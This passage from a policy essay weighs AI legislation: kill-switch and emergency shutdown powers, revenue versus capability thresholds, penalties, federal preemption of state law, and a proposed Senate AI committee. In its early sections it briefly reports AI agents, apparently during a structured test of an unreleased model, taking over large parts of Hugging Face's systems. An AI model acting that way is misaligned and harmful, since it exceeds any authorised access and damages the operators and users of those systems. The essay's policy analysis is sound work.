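A law can limit this discretion by requiring an agency to publish its criteria, explain its decisions, and meet a deadline. The American AI Security Act would let a developer deploy its model if the government didn't finish its review in time. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but it could also allow a dangerous model to be deployed because an understaffed agency missed the deadline.

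Court approval has a similar drawback. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took over large parts of its systems within days, so a full hearing could end after most of the damage had occurred. It might be better to let an agency stop a model immediately for a few days and require a judge to approve any longer stop. This would keep outside control over the official without delaying action in an emergency.

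### Staying out of the stricter tier

Companies have an incentive to stay just below any threshold that triggers expensive duties, and how easily they can do so depends on its wording. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing *and* an operator offering it to others had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model could therefore be on sale for some time before the law covered it, and a model that a company kept for its own research would never be covered. Anthropic's framework covers a developer of very large models with either high revenue *or* high research spending, so a laboratory that sold nothing could still be covered.

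The Kill Switch bill also excludes incidents that happen during structured tests. Lieu and his co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. That breach prompted the bill but would probably have been excluded on two separate grounds, because it began in a structured test and involved an unreleased model.

Revenue tests protect small companies from paperwork, but they don't measure danger. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote a Harvard study of possible AI-enabled terrorist attacks, told the Harvard Gazette that most of the threat would come from open-weight models and poorly protected closed ones. A small company could publish a dangerous open-weight model and never earn $500 million from it. If the law aims to prevent misuse, it should be able to cover such a company through a capability test, whatever the company earns.

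A company can also satisfy the wording of a rule without changing much. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a blog commentary by thezvi, doubts that any law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. It points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own separate safety policy. A company may do this in good faith, since it may promise more voluntarily than it wants courts to enforce. But when the documents are separate, a regulator who reads only the legal submission may learn little about how the company makes decisions.

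Resident examiners are the best available reply because they can compare the report with the work. But thezvi adds that the laboratories haven't given evaluators the full access they promised under their voluntary programmes, partly to protect their intellectual property. A law could guarantee access and punish examiners who leaked secrets.

Penalties also have to be large enough to deter violations. Defying an emergency order under the Kill Switch bill could cost $20 million a day. That would use up $500 million in 25 days, but a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $20 million in about three and a half hours. The EU's fines for general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, so the maximum rises with the company's turnover.

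### Keeping the tiers up to date

In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 2.4-fold (2^(6/4.7)) in the six months the hazard-level framework allows for writing the first levels. Levels based only on the models available at the time of writing could be out of date by the time they are published.

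Legislation is slower still. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and allow the federal government to block models. In early December, WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* still found no clear consensus on which core ideas could be included in a final law.

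Time is also short for the bills already before the House, because any that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will need new sponsors or have to be reintroduced. The next Congress may be more willing to act, with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks 60 Senate votes are probably achievable, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House.

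Legislators can avoid some of this delay by putting the duties in the statute and leaving the technical thresholds to an agency. The European Commission can already adjust the Act's compute threshold, and Cantwell wants NIST to update its standards regularly. This returns some discretion to officials, which is easier to accept if the statute limits the kinds of danger they may consider and requires them to publish a reason for each change.

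### Whether federal law should override state law

A single national procedure might prevent the states from trying their own. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) thinks a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state law. He argues from experience with other digital technologies that a patchwork of rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

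Many safety groups want a federal minimum that states can exceed. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked Congress for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, without overriding stronger state laws. Amodei also wants states to be free to go further in most areas, but his company's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are central to frontier safety.

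The FRONTIER Act, the House's main bipartisan bill, has moved in the same direction as Amodei. As introduced, it would bar states from adding substantive duties in those three areas. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would keep more protective state laws and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed.

A federal minimum would leave companies with more than one set of rules, but they could manage many of the differences. If one law requires an incident report in 15 days and another in 72 hours, a company can meet both by reporting within 72 hours. Using common documents also helps. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework that draws on both the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and SB 53, but warns that the sample may not fully comply with either.

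Shutdown powers are different, because a company can't follow both one state's order to stop a training run and another's decision to let it continue. More authorities also mean more chances of a mistake. If each of 50 states had an independent 1% chance a year of halting a model without good reason, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one needless halt in any given year. This is a good argument for giving a single national authority power over shutdowns and letting a state act only if that authority fails to.

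State experiments have already been valuable. Baker Botts found that Anthropic's draft borrows language from California's laws, and the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that a June forerunner of the FRONTIER Act used the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements the law to affect AI governance elsewhere. If Congress had blocked state rules in 2025, as some members tried to do, federal lawmakers would have had less to copy and no record of how companies responded.

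Congress could also make an override temporary. The June draft would have suspended state rules for three years, after which its supporters would have had to show that the federal system worked. Even a temporary override should wait until federal duties apply, or companies will have neither state nor federal rules to follow.

### A committee for AI

The Senate has a smaller version of the same problem. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI in letters to the two Democrats competing to lead the new majority, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. He wanted to bring together the Senate's work on AI because a working group Democrats had formed three years earlier had achieved little. Chris Van Hollen, one of the two candidates, agreed that AI affects too many areas for the present arrangement.

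Ron Wyden, who was due to lead the Finance Committee, wanted to know what the new committee would cover. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said taking AI away from his committee and others made no sense. Both men stood to lose influence, but existing committees also have staff who know banking, health or telecommunications, and some were already working on AI proposals. WPXI reported in early December that lawmakers had not settled the matter.

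The pending bills illustrate Hickenlooper's concern. One would have Homeland Security stop a model, another would have the NSA review it before release, and Anthropic's draft would let only the Commerce Department go to court. If Congress passed two of these without coordinating them, a developer could get conflicting instructions during an emergency. But a select committee that took over everything would have to write rules for hospitals and schools as well as frontier laboratories, and its members would know less about each than the committees they replaced.

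The Senate could limit the new committee to frontier safety and to resolving conflicts between bills, and leave AI in medicine or banking to the committees that already handle it. This is a form of matching inside a legislature. The division works only if senators can agree which bills concern frontier safety, and the chairs of existing committees would have reason to define the term narrowly to keep bills in their own committees.

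### Drawing the line

Graded laws settle part of the dispute between uniform and problem-specific approaches. Supporters of both can vote for the same bill and accept a common regulator without agreeing to a common set of restrictions.

A law can have graded duties on paper and still give people who favour one structure for everything most of what they want, depending on where the strictest tier begins. If that tier covers any general-purpose model, the law tightly controls nearly all advanced AI. If it applies only when someone can prove in court that a catastrophe is imminent, developers can publish almost anything.

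Even a ban has to define which systems it covers. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill is the closest thing in Congress to uniform strict control. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* explains that companies would have to suspend advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety requirements, and that superintelligence would be permanently illegal. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions or could threaten humanity. Someone would still have to decide which systems were advanced enough to suspend, and when a series of improvements amounted to superintelligence.

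Most graded proposals also vary the duties rather than the structure. Private companies would still build frontier models and decide who uses them, but they would face more inspection and a greater chance of a shutdown as the danger rises. None of the American proposals in the table would put a dangerous model under the joint control of several institutions. They match governance to the danger in a modest way, by adjusting duties, as the containment levels of 1976 did.

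Publishing a model's weights again raises the choice between uniform and problem-specific rules. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, and Cantwell wants special standards for them. A law could require thorough testing and audits of such a model and still fail if it let the developer decide whether to publish, because no later order could recall the copies. The strictest tier therefore has to require an authority to decide, before release, whether the developer may publish the weights.
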